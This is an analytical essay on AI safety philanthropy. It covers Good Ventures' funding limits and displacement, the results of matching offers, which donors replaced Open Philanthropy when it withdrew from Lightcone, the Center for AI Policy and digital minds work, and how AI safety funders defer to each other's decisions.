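A policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it, whereas a research lab can do the same experiment with anyone's money. Legislators and journalists may look up who paid for a report before deciding whether to trust it. Coefficient Giving's view that policy groups need donors who fit their politics is plausible, though it cites no study. A conservative think tank funded entirely by one Silicon Valley couple will have trouble persuading conservatives that it shares their concerns.

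Both the number of donors and their identities matter. An anonymous gift through a donor-advised fund makes a group less dependent on Good Ventures but doesn't improve its standing. A gift from Dustin Moskovitz through SFF also does little for the group's standing, because SFF's public tables name him and anyone who objects to his money can still find it.

Policy groups may even welcome displacement. Suppose the organization in the table is a think tank working on European policy, with a 50% limit and a full budget. A German donor gives it $500,000, and Coefficient Giving reduces its grant by the same amount. The think tank has no more money than before, but Coefficient Giving's share has fallen from 50% to 33%, and the think tank can now point to a European backer. It could value those changes more than another $500,000 from California.

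### Are outside grants two to five times as cost-effective?

Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the least valuable grants that Good Ventures makes. It cites the grants that Good Ventures turns down, the need for varied donors, its own blind spots, and the field's overall shortage of money. It gives no calculation for the estimate, which appears in an appeal for new donors.

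The funding limit can't produce such a multiple by itself. Set the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar at 1, and let *v* be the value of a dollar at the organization the outside donor is considering. If the donor's dollar releases *r* dollars from Good Ventures, those dollars do *v* worth of good each instead of 1. The outside dollar is then worth:

*v* + *r* × (*v* − 1)

Under a 50% limit *r* is 1. If Good Ventures doesn't react, *r* is 0, and with full displacement it is −1.

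| Value of a dollar at the organization (*v*) | Releases $1 | No reaction | Displaces $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If the organization is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, a one-to-one match adds no value, because it only moves Good Ventures' money between equally good uses. A multiple of 2 with the match requires an organization 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and a multiple of 5 requires one 3 times as good. Someone who counted the released dollar as free would get a multiple of 2 even when *v* is 1. The published claim doesn't show whether Coefficient Giving avoided this mistake.

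Still, a multiple of 2 seems plausible for some grants. If a group would be an excellent use of money but has already received as much as Good Ventures can give it, the next dollar there may well do much more good than Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The same is true of a strong conservative group that Good Ventures has declined to fund for reasons other than quality. A multiple of 5 is harder to accept as typical, because it requires either a very strong group with a match or, without a match, a grant 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal one.

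The claim also dates from October 2025, before Coefficient Giving's planned AI spending for 2026 rose to about $1 billion. A larger budget probably makes Good Ventures' marginal grants weaker, which would raise the multiple. But more outside donors have arrived since then and may have funded the best opportunities.

Donors can check part of the claim by asking what Good Ventures will do if they don't give. If it would fund the group anyway, the last column of the table applies, and the donor's dollar is worth about as much as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, no matter how good the group is.

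### Matching offers compared

Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, but its account doesn't include the recipients or amounts. The table shows five offers with published terms. A match rate also limits the funder's share of the combined total. For example, a funder that adds $2 for each outside dollar can supply two thirds of it.

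| Offer | Added per outside dollar | Maximum | Matcher's share of matched money | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), 2023 | $2 | $3.5m | 67% | Fully used in under five months |
| Open Philanthropy, for the EA Infrastructure Fund, 2023 | $2 | $3.5m | 67% | $1.3m used by 21 December 2023 |
| SFF matching pledges, 2025 | Grantee chooses, e.g. $0.25 to $4 | $9.71m across the round | 20% to 80% at those rates | None published |
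| Jaan Tallinn, for Lightcone Commons, 2026 | $10m once others give $10m | $10m | 50% or less | Round expected to total about $45m |
| Jaan Tallinn, for SFF's AI lab inspection prize | $0.50 | $5m | 33% | Still open |

The two Open Philanthropy matches replaced fixed grants. Both Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, which ran the two funds, wanted EA Funds to depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it. Money from very large donors didn't qualify for matching, because the funds might then have become dependent on another big funder. calebp's *EA Funds organisational update* sets out the terms and forecasts what each fund would raise by default, which makes it the most informative of the five.

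He expected donations of about $120,000 a month for the LTFF and $67,000 a month for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects. Over five months that comes to $600,000 and $335,000. By 21 December donors had given the LTFF about $1.75 million, which was nearly three times the forecast and the amount needed to use up its match. They had given the EA Infrastructure Fund about $650,000, nearly twice the forecast.

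Not all of that was due to the match. The forecasts extrapolated from a few recent months after a decline in donations, and December is an unusually good time to raise money. Linch (2023), who handled EA Funds' public communications, had also launched an appeal for about $2.7 million for the LTFF and $1.7 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund over the same period. Some people probably gave because they learned that the funds were short of money, and would have given without a match. The two funds had the same match rate but very different results, which suggests that donors' opinion of each fund mattered too.

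Open Philanthropy's contribution probably wasn't new money for the field. Claire Zabel, who oversaw the match there, wrote that it would likely have gone to other grants in the same portfolio. If all the donations above the forecast were new, Open Philanthropy spent $3.5 million to draw about $1.15 million in extra donations to the LTFF. That is a poor rate for raising money, though Zabel's stated purpose was to give people outside Open Philanthropy more say over how much the funds received.

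The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has looser rules for its pledges. According to its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a donation counts toward the match even if the donor had promised it before the pledge or had never heard of it. Donations from foundations and other large philanthropists also count, unless the grantee chooses to exclude them. The rules exclude only money that comes directly or indirectly from SFF or the round's own funders.

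Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025, so those rules let a grantee claim his money with a payment from Open Philanthropy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, had a $300,000 pledge from SFF and a much larger two-year grant from Open Philanthropy. A payment from that grant after SFF's announcement could have counted toward the pledge even if the institute had found no new donors. There is no evidence that this happened. The rules should prevent it in 2026, because Moskovitz is now one of SFF's funders.

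SFF's software also raises the scores of applicants who ask for a pledge, to reflect the outside money the pledge is expected to attract. This makes sense if the pledge causes the donations. If the donations would have arrived anyway, the bonus favors organizations that were already good at raising money over those that weren't.

The 2025 round left room for more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the grants its evaluators' preferences would support with another $5 million or $15 million. METR, already recommended for $548,000, would get $220,000 more with the extra $5 million and $1.21 million more with the extra $15 million. An outside donor who gave METR $500,000 at that point was unlikely to displace Tallinn's money from the same round, and could have released some of METR's $428,000 pledge. SFF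 published the list after setting Tallinn's contribution, much as GiveWell had announced Good Ventures' grants first.

Tallinn's offer to Lightcone Commons depends on other funders giving $10 million, so most outside dollars have no effect on it. The other funders that *Lightcone Commons* listed at the launch planned to give about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the total would have been $9.3 million, and Tallinn's money would have been in doubt. Another $100,000 from someone else would not have led Tallinn to give more. The LTFF, which accounted for some of the $14.3 million, needed no encouragement to give, since it was closing and had to spend its remaining money somewhere.

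Lightcone Commons addresses the Alice and Bob problem with a cost-sharing rule. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, so funders with $10 million and $5 million would pay $60,000 and $30,000 of a $90,000 grant. If only one of them thinks the project should get more, that funder pays the extra alone. A funder can still leave a project off its list in the hope that others will pay, but the others can revise their choices in response, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result.

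### What would show that a match raised new money?

The simplest evidence would be how much donors gave in total before and after the match, but EA Funds' figures show only what its own funds received. A person who gives $10,000 to the LTFF because of a match, and $10,000 less to another AI safety group, has not increased the field's total funding. It is also unclear how much new funds add to the total. Ville and Jona, who surveyed effective altruism funding in 2023, found that four new grantmaking bodies had committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, but they couldn't tell how much of it was additional, since some came from existing donors such as Tallinn.

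SFF is well placed to do better because grantees must send it copies of their donor acknowledgments to claim a pledge. It could use these to count how many donors were new and how many gave more than in the previous year. The last deadline for the 2025 pledges passed on 30 September 2026, and even a single table of the amounts pledged and claimed would be useful. A high claim rate alone would be weak evidence that the pledges increased giving, because gifts promised in advance count.

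A stronger test would vary the offer. In a comment on GiveWell's 2015 post, Michael Dickens suggested filling one charity's funding gap and offering to match donations to another, or switching between the two policies from year to year. A funder with dozens of similar grantees could randomly choose which ones get part of their money as a matching pledge and which get it all unconditionally. If the first group raises no more from other donors than the second, the match has only made the first group's income less certain.

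The funder must also be willing to keep the money when a match fails. If SFF replaced an unclaimed pledge with an ordinary grant the following year, donors would learn that the organization would get the money whether or not they gave. They would then have the same reason to hold back that GiveWell's donors would have had if Good Ventures had filled every gap in February.

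## Who stepped in when Open Philanthropy declined or withdrew?

Other donors have sometimes replaced money that Open Philanthropy refused or stopped giving, but rarely all of it and rarely for more than a year or two at a time. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, has kept going partly through public appeals. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, got nothing from Open Philanthropy or seven other funders in 2025 and closed. In technical research, smaller funders probably filled only part of the gap, and Open Philanthropy did the most to close it by increasing its own giving in 2025.

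### Refusals, ended grants and abandoned areas

Open Philanthropy's staff can refuse an application or stop renewing a grantee's support. Good Ventures can also stop funding a whole area, whatever the staff think of the groups in it.

When Open Philanthropy turns down a new applicant, the applicant usually has to give up its plans but keeps its current income. Losing an existing grant is harder because the grantee already has salaries to pay, though Open Philanthropy sometimes makes a final "exit grant" to give it time to adjust. When Good Ventures leaves an area, several organizations start looking for new donors at once, and they often approach the same few.

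Open Philanthropy staff who reject an application have usually decided that the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas Good Ventures can leave an area without anyone necessarily having found fault with a particular group. A smaller funder looking for strong projects that lack money should therefore have more success in the areas Good Ventures has left than among rejected applications.

### Why Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024

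Good Ventures used to approve almost every grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it, according to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. He wrote this in the discussion under *lukeprog's quick takes*, posts by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The arrangement changed in 2024, when Open Philanthropy announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term, but would keep increasing its giving in most of its existing areas.

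The sub-causes that Good Ventures stopped funding accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Five percent of that would be $30 million, about three quarters of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave in 2024. Much of this money was not for AI safety. The announcement didn't list the areas, but one commenter named wild animals, invertebrates, gene editing and digital minds. Research on digital minds asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Good Ventures also stopped funding projects that involved building the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong.

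Dustin Moskovitz explained in the comments that he and Open Philanthropy had come to treat money as almost unlimited and had wrongly assumed that everything else they needed was too. Every area, he said, also used up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress, though he minded this less for work he believed in. Insect welfare didn't need much money, but he had thought about it for a long time without being convinced, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

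Several commenters suspected that Moskovitz was mainly protecting his reputation. He called "PR risk" too narrow a description and withdrew one comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. But he also said he couldn't separate himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm.

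One commenter suggested giving an endowment to an independent regrantor, so that someone else would answer for the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team convinced him that critics would blame him anyway. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Many people in the city associated Moskovitz with Boudin because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin, although Moskovitz hadn't voted for him. In 2026 Moskovitz put $29 million into SFF's round, so he seems to have become more comfortable with this risk.

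Habryka objected that Good Ventures was blacklisting particular methods and associations, not just reducing its number of priorities. Lightcone still couldn't get a grant, even though it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. He also argued that unusual work of this kind had drawn other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, into the field. Moskovitz found that hard to believe and thought a different approach might have attracted many more donors. Neither had much evidence about what those donors would otherwise have done.

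### The documented cases

The table covers cases in which the funder or the affected organization has confirmed the refusal or withdrawal.

| Case | Date | What it lost | Who replaced it, and how much | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone's work other than LessWrong (ended grant) | 2023 | Further support after a $370,000 exit grant | Four individuals gave Lightcone as a whole $2.15m | Same year | Total spending fell from about $8m to $3m a year |
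| Lightspeed Grants, a Lightcone project (refusal) | 2023 | Development and running costs, amount never settled | No full replacement | About three years until a similar project started | Habryka largely stopped work on it, then launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 |
| LessWrong (abandoned area) | 2024 | About $1.3m a year | Public appeals raised at least $1.6m, then $1.46m | Months | Still running, but raising money every year |
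| Digital minds work at Rethink Priorities (abandoned area) | 2024 | Amount not published | Some short-term money | Months | Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025 |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy (abandoned area) | By late 2024 | Access to Good Ventures | Other donors advised by Open Philanthropy, amount not published | Not known | Good Ventures agreed to consider more of it in October 2025 |
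| Center for AI Policy (refusal) | 2025 | Open Philanthropy's support for a $1.6m annual budget | Nobody in time | None | Closed |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received money from Open Philanthropy in earlier years and from SFF in 2025. That sequence alone doesn't show that Open Philanthropy turned MIRI down, because a grantee can also stop applying.

### Lightcone Infrastructure

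Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* lists an initial $4.5 million over two years, beginning in September 2022. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) lists another $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else. Open Philanthropy's staff made that first cut. Good Ventures ended the remaining support a year later, although by Habryka's account most of the staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

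The 2023 decision hurt Lightspeed Grants. Habryka wanted it to attract large donors besides Tallinn, and he asked Open Philanthropy to pay for its development and operations, but not for the grants themselves. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, he says that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it wasn't interested in any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong, and that it had never asked how much money he needed.

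One commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since he was the donor already using the system. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the project would have depended on the funder it was meant to balance. That is a reasonable objection to permanent support but a weaker objection to covering start-up costs. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged the work, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. In 2026 he became one of the largest funders of Lightcone Commons, which has much the same purpose.

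Individual donors were the first to help Lightcone. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000. These gifts also had to make up for money from the FTX Future Fund, so it is impossible to say how much of the total replaced Open Philanthropy's funding.

SFF kept funding Lightcone but could not easily replace Open Philanthropy. About half of SFF's evaluators usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Other organizations that are well connected in a small field may also have trouble finding evaluators who are free to support them. Tallinn had also helped Lightcone with a legal settlement, and in return he planned to pay only half of any future SFF recommendation until the withheld half reached $1.29 million.

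Lightcone then appealed to the public, saying at the end of 2024 that it needed about $3 million for the next year. It raised at least $1.6 million. A year later, habryka (2025) asked for about $2 million more in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised, which was 73% of the goal and almost exactly what Open Philanthropy's last two grants had provided per year.

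Four of Manifund's regrantors also gave Lightcone $135,000 between June 2025 and January 2026 to fill a funding gap they knew about. One of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that Lightcone tended to have a harder time getting money from "the usual suspects". Another, Thomas Larsen, said it couldn't get funding from many of the usual places.

The fall in spending from $8 million to $3 million overstates Lightcone's losses, because the larger figure dates from when it was building Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley. Excluding construction, its spending had averaged about $2.3 million a year from 2020 to early 2023. Lightcone replaced a major funder by appealing to thousands of regular readers on its own website, which few other organizations could have done.

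### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had no such audience. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations in May 2025 with about $150,000 left. The center had ten staff and needed at least $133,000 a month, so it could pay them only until the end of May.

A year earlier, several donors had each promised Green-Lowe a six-figure sum after a half-hour call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He listed eight funders who had turned him down or not replied: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). None gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had more promising options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third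 parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

A funder would have had to act within a few weeks to save CAIP, and two possible funders were too slow. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also makes grants, would announce its decision in June, and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. CAIP would have needed about $530,000 to cover June to September. SFF had funded CAIP before and could have made a faster Speculation Grant, but the grant would have had to be very large to keep ten people employed for four months.

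Replacement funding was also harder to find because CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that can lobby without the limits placed on charities. Gifts to such groups aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't make them. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal said that press coverage linking AI safety advocates to their donors had made funding this kind of work riskier for well-known donors.

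People who knew how funders saw CAIP later put more of the blame on the center itself. It had hired too quickly, some employees were in roles that didn't suit them, and two members of its founding team left early after disagreements about strategy. SFF backed three other advocacy groups in 2025, so some money for this work was available. CAIP's closure shows that having many possible funders doesn't help an organization if most of them reject it, but it is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's refusal alone caused the closure.

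### Digital minds

Moskovitz said that he regarded digital minds as within the "circle of moral concern" and that work on them needed little money. He hoped someone would fund it and also help explain and defend it publicly. Other donors partly did so.

Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, estimated that it had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience because of the change. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a member of its staff called this estimate speculative and said the organisation had raised some replacement money but secured no long-term commitments. Its insect welfare work lost the same donor, but the Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, agreed to support that work through 2026.

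Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare, had smaller funders from the start. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos about a year later. Manifund reports that Eleos has since raised more than $2 million from funders such as Macroscopic and Longview, and that it carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. These sums are small compared with total funding in the field, but they were enough to sustain research on a new subject while Open Philanthropy, its largest potential donor, did not fund it.

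On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and some research on long-term strategy. Open Philanthropy said this would make little practical difference because by then it could take good opportunities to other donors. The funding gap for Rethink Priorities had lasted more than a year.

### Right-of-center policy groups

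In late 2024, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, and Good Ventures still funded work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place people in policy jobs. Even after the change in October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that some conservative groups might not be a good fit.

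Muehlhauser denied that these groups were short of money. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that after years of looking his team had found only a few groups that met its standard. Habryka thought the team didn't know most of the people who could do the work. He knew of one or two such projects that had found money, and he thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been slightly unhelpful to them. He also doubted that outside donors could replace Good Ventures, which he estimated supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced.

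Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, especially for his own team. Whichever of them was right in 2024, donors other than Good Ventures provided about a fifth of the money Open Philanthropy directed in 2025. That figure covers every cause, so we can't tell from it how much reached conservative AI policy groups.

Some critics went further and claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided anything right of center. In the comments on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one reader pointed to its grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration and to the American Conservative Union for work on criminal justice. Those grants show that Open Philanthropy has not always avoided such groups, but they were for causes other than AI safety, and the second dates from 2021. Habryka had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for American right-of-center groups,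 and it found none. Such a search can easily miss groups whose politics aren't obvious from a grant's title.

The funding gap is documented, but no affected group is identified, because Muehlhauser didn't name any that Good Ventures had refused. The Foundation for American Innovation is the nearest example, but it doesn't show an outside donor stepping in. Moskovitz, the donor behind Good Ventures, provided most of the foundation's SFF money in 2026, though different people made the decision.

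### Did other funders fill the gap in technical research?

A much larger gap may have opened in technical safety research. An October 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grant database found that its technical grants, excluding those for evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave), had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

The real fall may have been smaller. The year wasn't over, and Open Philanthropy often takes months to publish its grants. Multi-year awards from 2022 were still paying for research in 2024. The figure also excludes evaluations, which many people consider an important part of technical safety. Open Philanthropy's total AI safety giving was growing while this category shrank.

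An 80% fall leaves a gap four times as large as the remaining funding. If Open Philanthropy still gave $5 million for such research, for example, other funders would have needed to add $20 million to restore the 2022 level. They would also have had to replace grants from the FTX Future Fund, which had since closed.

SFF's giving rose by about $11 million from 2023 to 2024. AISTOF, which started in September 2023, gave about $15 million in 2025. If AISTOF gave as much in 2024, the two funders' combined giving rose by at most $26 million that year. Even if all of that increase went to technical research other than evaluations, it would have filled the gap only if Open Philanthropy's remaining grants for such research came to $6.5 million or less. However, much of SFF's money went to policy groups and other causes.

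Applicants could also turn to the LTFF, which described itself as the most obvious and sometimes the only place to apply for a significant share of technical safety work, especially for early-stage researchers outside academia. It could support many individual researchers, but it was far smaller than SFF, shrank sharply in 2025, and couldn't replace a funder that paid for whole laboratories.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy first admitted that it had been slow to fund technical research. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving described itself as "playing catch-up" and said it was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of this work. Its total AI safety giving more than doubled that year, and the increase alone exceeded the combined giving of SFF, AISTOF and the LTFF.

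Smaller funders therefore seem to have kept some projects and people going until Open Philanthropy changed its mind. This may have been very valuable to those researchers, but the value is hard to measure because most of AISTOF's recipients aren't public, and teams that ran out of money in 2023 would be missing from the 2025 grant applicants.

### When a smaller funder came first

Smaller funders sometimes back a group before Open Philanthropy has considered it. Manifund's regrantors did this for Timaeus in August 2023, well before it merged into Resolution. Manifund calculates that if their $143,000 had bought shares, the stake would have been worth $7.6 million, 53 times as much, by the time Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting program had cost in total.

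This is a good argument for small early grants, but the calculation measures success by how much money a large funder later provides. A regrantor could therefore score well just by guessing what Coefficient Giving will like, and good research that Coefficient Giving never funds would count for much less.

Timaeus also ended up inside an organization with only one funder. Manifund's regrantors had decided independently whether to help start the group, but three years later its work depended entirely on Coefficient Giving. Even when several funders are willing to start organizations, those organizations may rely on a single funder once they grow.

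Other early Manifund grantees later received money from a wider mix of funders. Manifund was the first outside funder of ChinaTalk, a publication then operating on $35,000 a year. Two regrantors gave it $38,000 in 2023 and 2024, and it now has five full-time staff and money from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. Neuronpedia, which builds tools for examining the inside of AI models, started with $2,500 from Manifund and later received money from AISTOF, the LTFF and SFF. Apollo Research is a counterexample, because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already provided $2 million when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 in its first year.

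### After FTX collapsed

Open Philanthropy itself stepped in when the FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022, inviting applications from grantees who had lost their funding and whose work fit its priorities.

Lightcone needed more than a replacement grant. It returned about half of the money it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% of that money on legal fees. Tallinn and the company that runs SFF provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and this help later reduced its SFF grants. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants gave Lightcone some income during the dispute, but within about a year Good Ventures had ruled out further grants.

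Open Philanthropy could take on some of these grantees because it was larger than the fund that had failed. If Open Philanthropy left, no other funder could do the same for its grantees. Replacing even a fifth of its 2025 giving would have taken about $70 million, twice SFF's entire round that year.

The rescue also left more of the field dependent on one donor. Moskovitz wrote in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with many donors, and that he became "quite fixated" on the problem again after FTX disappeared. A year and a half later, he was cutting areas partly because he hoped others would take them on.

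### The cases nobody hears about

Most refusals are private. Coefficient Giving publishes the grants it makes but not the names of applicants it turns down. Applicants may also keep quiet because they want to apply again or worry that other funders will think less of them. Habryka guessed that public criticism of Good Ventures could hurt an organization's chances of a grant, although he agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to work with their critics.

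Organizations that survive are also more likely to report what happened to them. Suppose Open Philanthropy turns away 40 groups. Other funders support 10 of them, and 8 of those say so publicly. The other 30 close or shrink, and only 3 publicly explain why. Someone searching for cases would find these 11 and conclude that 73% of rejected groups found other money, when the true figure is 25%.

The bias can also run the other way. A group that finds a new donor has no reason to make a public appeal, while one that is about to close has little to lose by naming everyone who refused it, as CAIP did. There are too few documented cases to tell which effect is stronger, so we can't calculate a success rate from the table.

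Even public appeals often don't reveal who withdrew. In 2025 Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, asked for urgent support because its funding was due to end in June. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, of which $115,000 came from the site's regrantors, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Another regrantor, Gavin Leech, compared Apart with BlueDot, Non-trivial, AI Safety Camp and aisafety.info, and said three of those four also struggled to get money from institutions. He didn't name the three or the institutions that had turned them down.

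Manifund's staff compiled its list of successes by picking the best results from more than 300 grants with help from an AI model, so the list shows what an early grant can achieve but not how often it does. No list includes projects that never started. For example, a researcher who hears that Good Ventures has left an area may take another job without applying to anyone.

Coefficient Giving could fix part of this without embarrassing any applicant. It could report how many organizations it refused or stopped funding each year, how many were still operating two years later, and how many of those had found the money elsewhere.

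## Do AI safety funders defer to one another?

AI safety funders sometimes change their decisions because of what another funder has done, and several have said so publicly. They ask one another why an applicant got no money, pass applications along, and skip projects they expect someone else to pay for. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Grant records alone can't show it, because two funders who never speak may choose the same organizations by reading the same applications carefully.

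Deference reduces the protection a group gets from having several possible funders. If five funders judge independently, a group wrongly rejected by one still has four more chances, but it has only one chance in total if the other four wait to see what Coefficient Giving does.

### Four behaviors that look alike

If a smaller funder turns down a research group that Coefficient Giving has already rejected, it may have taken the first refusal as a warning, or it may have found the same weakness on its own. If Coefficient Giving funds the group and the smaller funder doesn't, the smaller funder may think the work is poor, or it may think the work is excellent but already paid for.

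The table shows the pattern each behavior should leave.

| Behavior | Timing | Amounts | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another funder's approval | Grants cluster soon after news of the first one | The group gets more, even if it no longer needs much | The first funder's name or reputation |
| Treating a refusal as a warning | Other funders lose interest once they hear of the refusal | The group gets less, although it now needs more | Concerns that the first funder passed on |
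| Expecting another funder to pay | The funder holds back early, then returns if the other refuses | Its grant shrinks by about what it expects the other to give | Praise for the project, or no comment on its quality |
| Reaching the same view independently | Either funder may decide first, often before it could know the other's view | News of the other's decision changes nothing | Details of the project, which differ between funders |

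An unexpected refusal is the most useful event for testing whether funders defer to one another. If Coefficient Giving turns down an organization everyone expected it to fund, funders who treat this as a warning will give less, those who had been leaving the organization to Coefficient Giving will give more, and independent funders will give the same as before.

These reactions may not show up in total funding. Suppose ten smaller funders each planned to give the organization $50,000. After the refusal, three withdraw and three others double their grants to fill the gap. The organization still gets $500,000 from the ten, the same as if they had all ignored the refusal. A study would therefore have to track each funder separately.

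Dates can also mislead, because funders often publish a grant months after deciding on it, and their staff may have talked long before that. A second funder may also be responding to an improvement the first grant paid for, such as a good researcher, rather than deferring to the first funder. Comparing groups that the first funder narrowly approved with groups it narrowly refused would help, provided the second funder decided before the first grant had paid for much work.

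Some apparent responses to another funder's grant are only accounting adjustments. When an applicant to Lightspeed Grants already had a fast Speculation Grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counted that money toward the amount Lightspeed recommended. A group with a $40,000 Speculation Grant and a $100,000 recommendation would thus get another $60,000. The two programs were just avoiding paying the same money twice, but in a spreadsheet it looks as if one funder gave less because another had given.

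### Following an approval

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) gives the clearest account of donors relying on another funder's expected approval. Zhang evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Several donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could pay faster. They hadn't asked the LTFF for its view. The manager looked into these grants and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of the projects and that others seemed unlikely to meet its standard.

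Zhang disguised the cases, sometimes by changing details or merging several into one, and chose them partly because they were interesting. They are good evidence that donors do this, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

In a more favorable example, Manifund says that early public comments from two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped the research group Timaeus raise more from SFF. This is plausible, although Manifund was promoting its regranting program when it made the claim. The comments may also have worked by giving SFF's evaluators information about Timaeus. The evaluators would be deferring only if they were swayed by who wrote the comments rather than by the arguments in them.

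SFF's rules give early approvals a formal role. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each award Speculation Grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. According to Manifund, applicants guarantee themselves a place in SFF's next main round by getting one of these grants, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. The evaluators therefore mostly see projects that at least one Speculator has already funded, though they remain free to disagree with that decision.

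Lightcone Commons gives its "direct grantors" a reason to predict what other funders will approve. They can fund a project immediately and get their money back from whatever the next round allocates to it. If the round's funders allocate nothing, the direct grantor apparently gets nothing back. This rewards good judgement if the funders judge well, but it also makes unpopular projects more expensive to support.

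Lack of time is another reason for funders to defer to one another. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the SFF evaluator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds and still couldn't investigate every promising application seriously, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". He doesn't say that those heuristics included other funders' decisions, so his account is only evidence of pressure to defer.

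### Asking why another funder declined

New funders worry about adverse selection, meaning that they will receive mostly applicants that better-informed funders have turned away. Zhang thinks the worry is reasonable. If a fairly well-known project has no money from the established funders, there is a good chance those funders have looked at it and said no, sometimes for private reasons.

In one of Zhang's examples, another funder's rejection was a useful warning. The LTFF learned that the funder had rejected an applicant, and Zhang asked that funder for help. The funder described serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do a lot of damage. The LTFF would have had trouble discovering these problems from the application.

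In a contrasting example, Zhang had minor concerns about an applicant's record and began to investigate, but a different funder gave the applicant money first, apparently without the same checks. Zhang later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If every funder had waited for the LTFF to finish investigating, the applicant would have been delayed needlessly.

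Funders rarely publish their reasons for refusing. Zhang lists several obstacles: some information is confidential, explanations take time to write, and public criticism can provoke anger and might deter good applicants. Other funders often don't think to ask, and applicants don't always mention earlier refusals. A new funder may therefore not know whether earlier funders considered the project at all, or whether they rejected it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that apply only to them.

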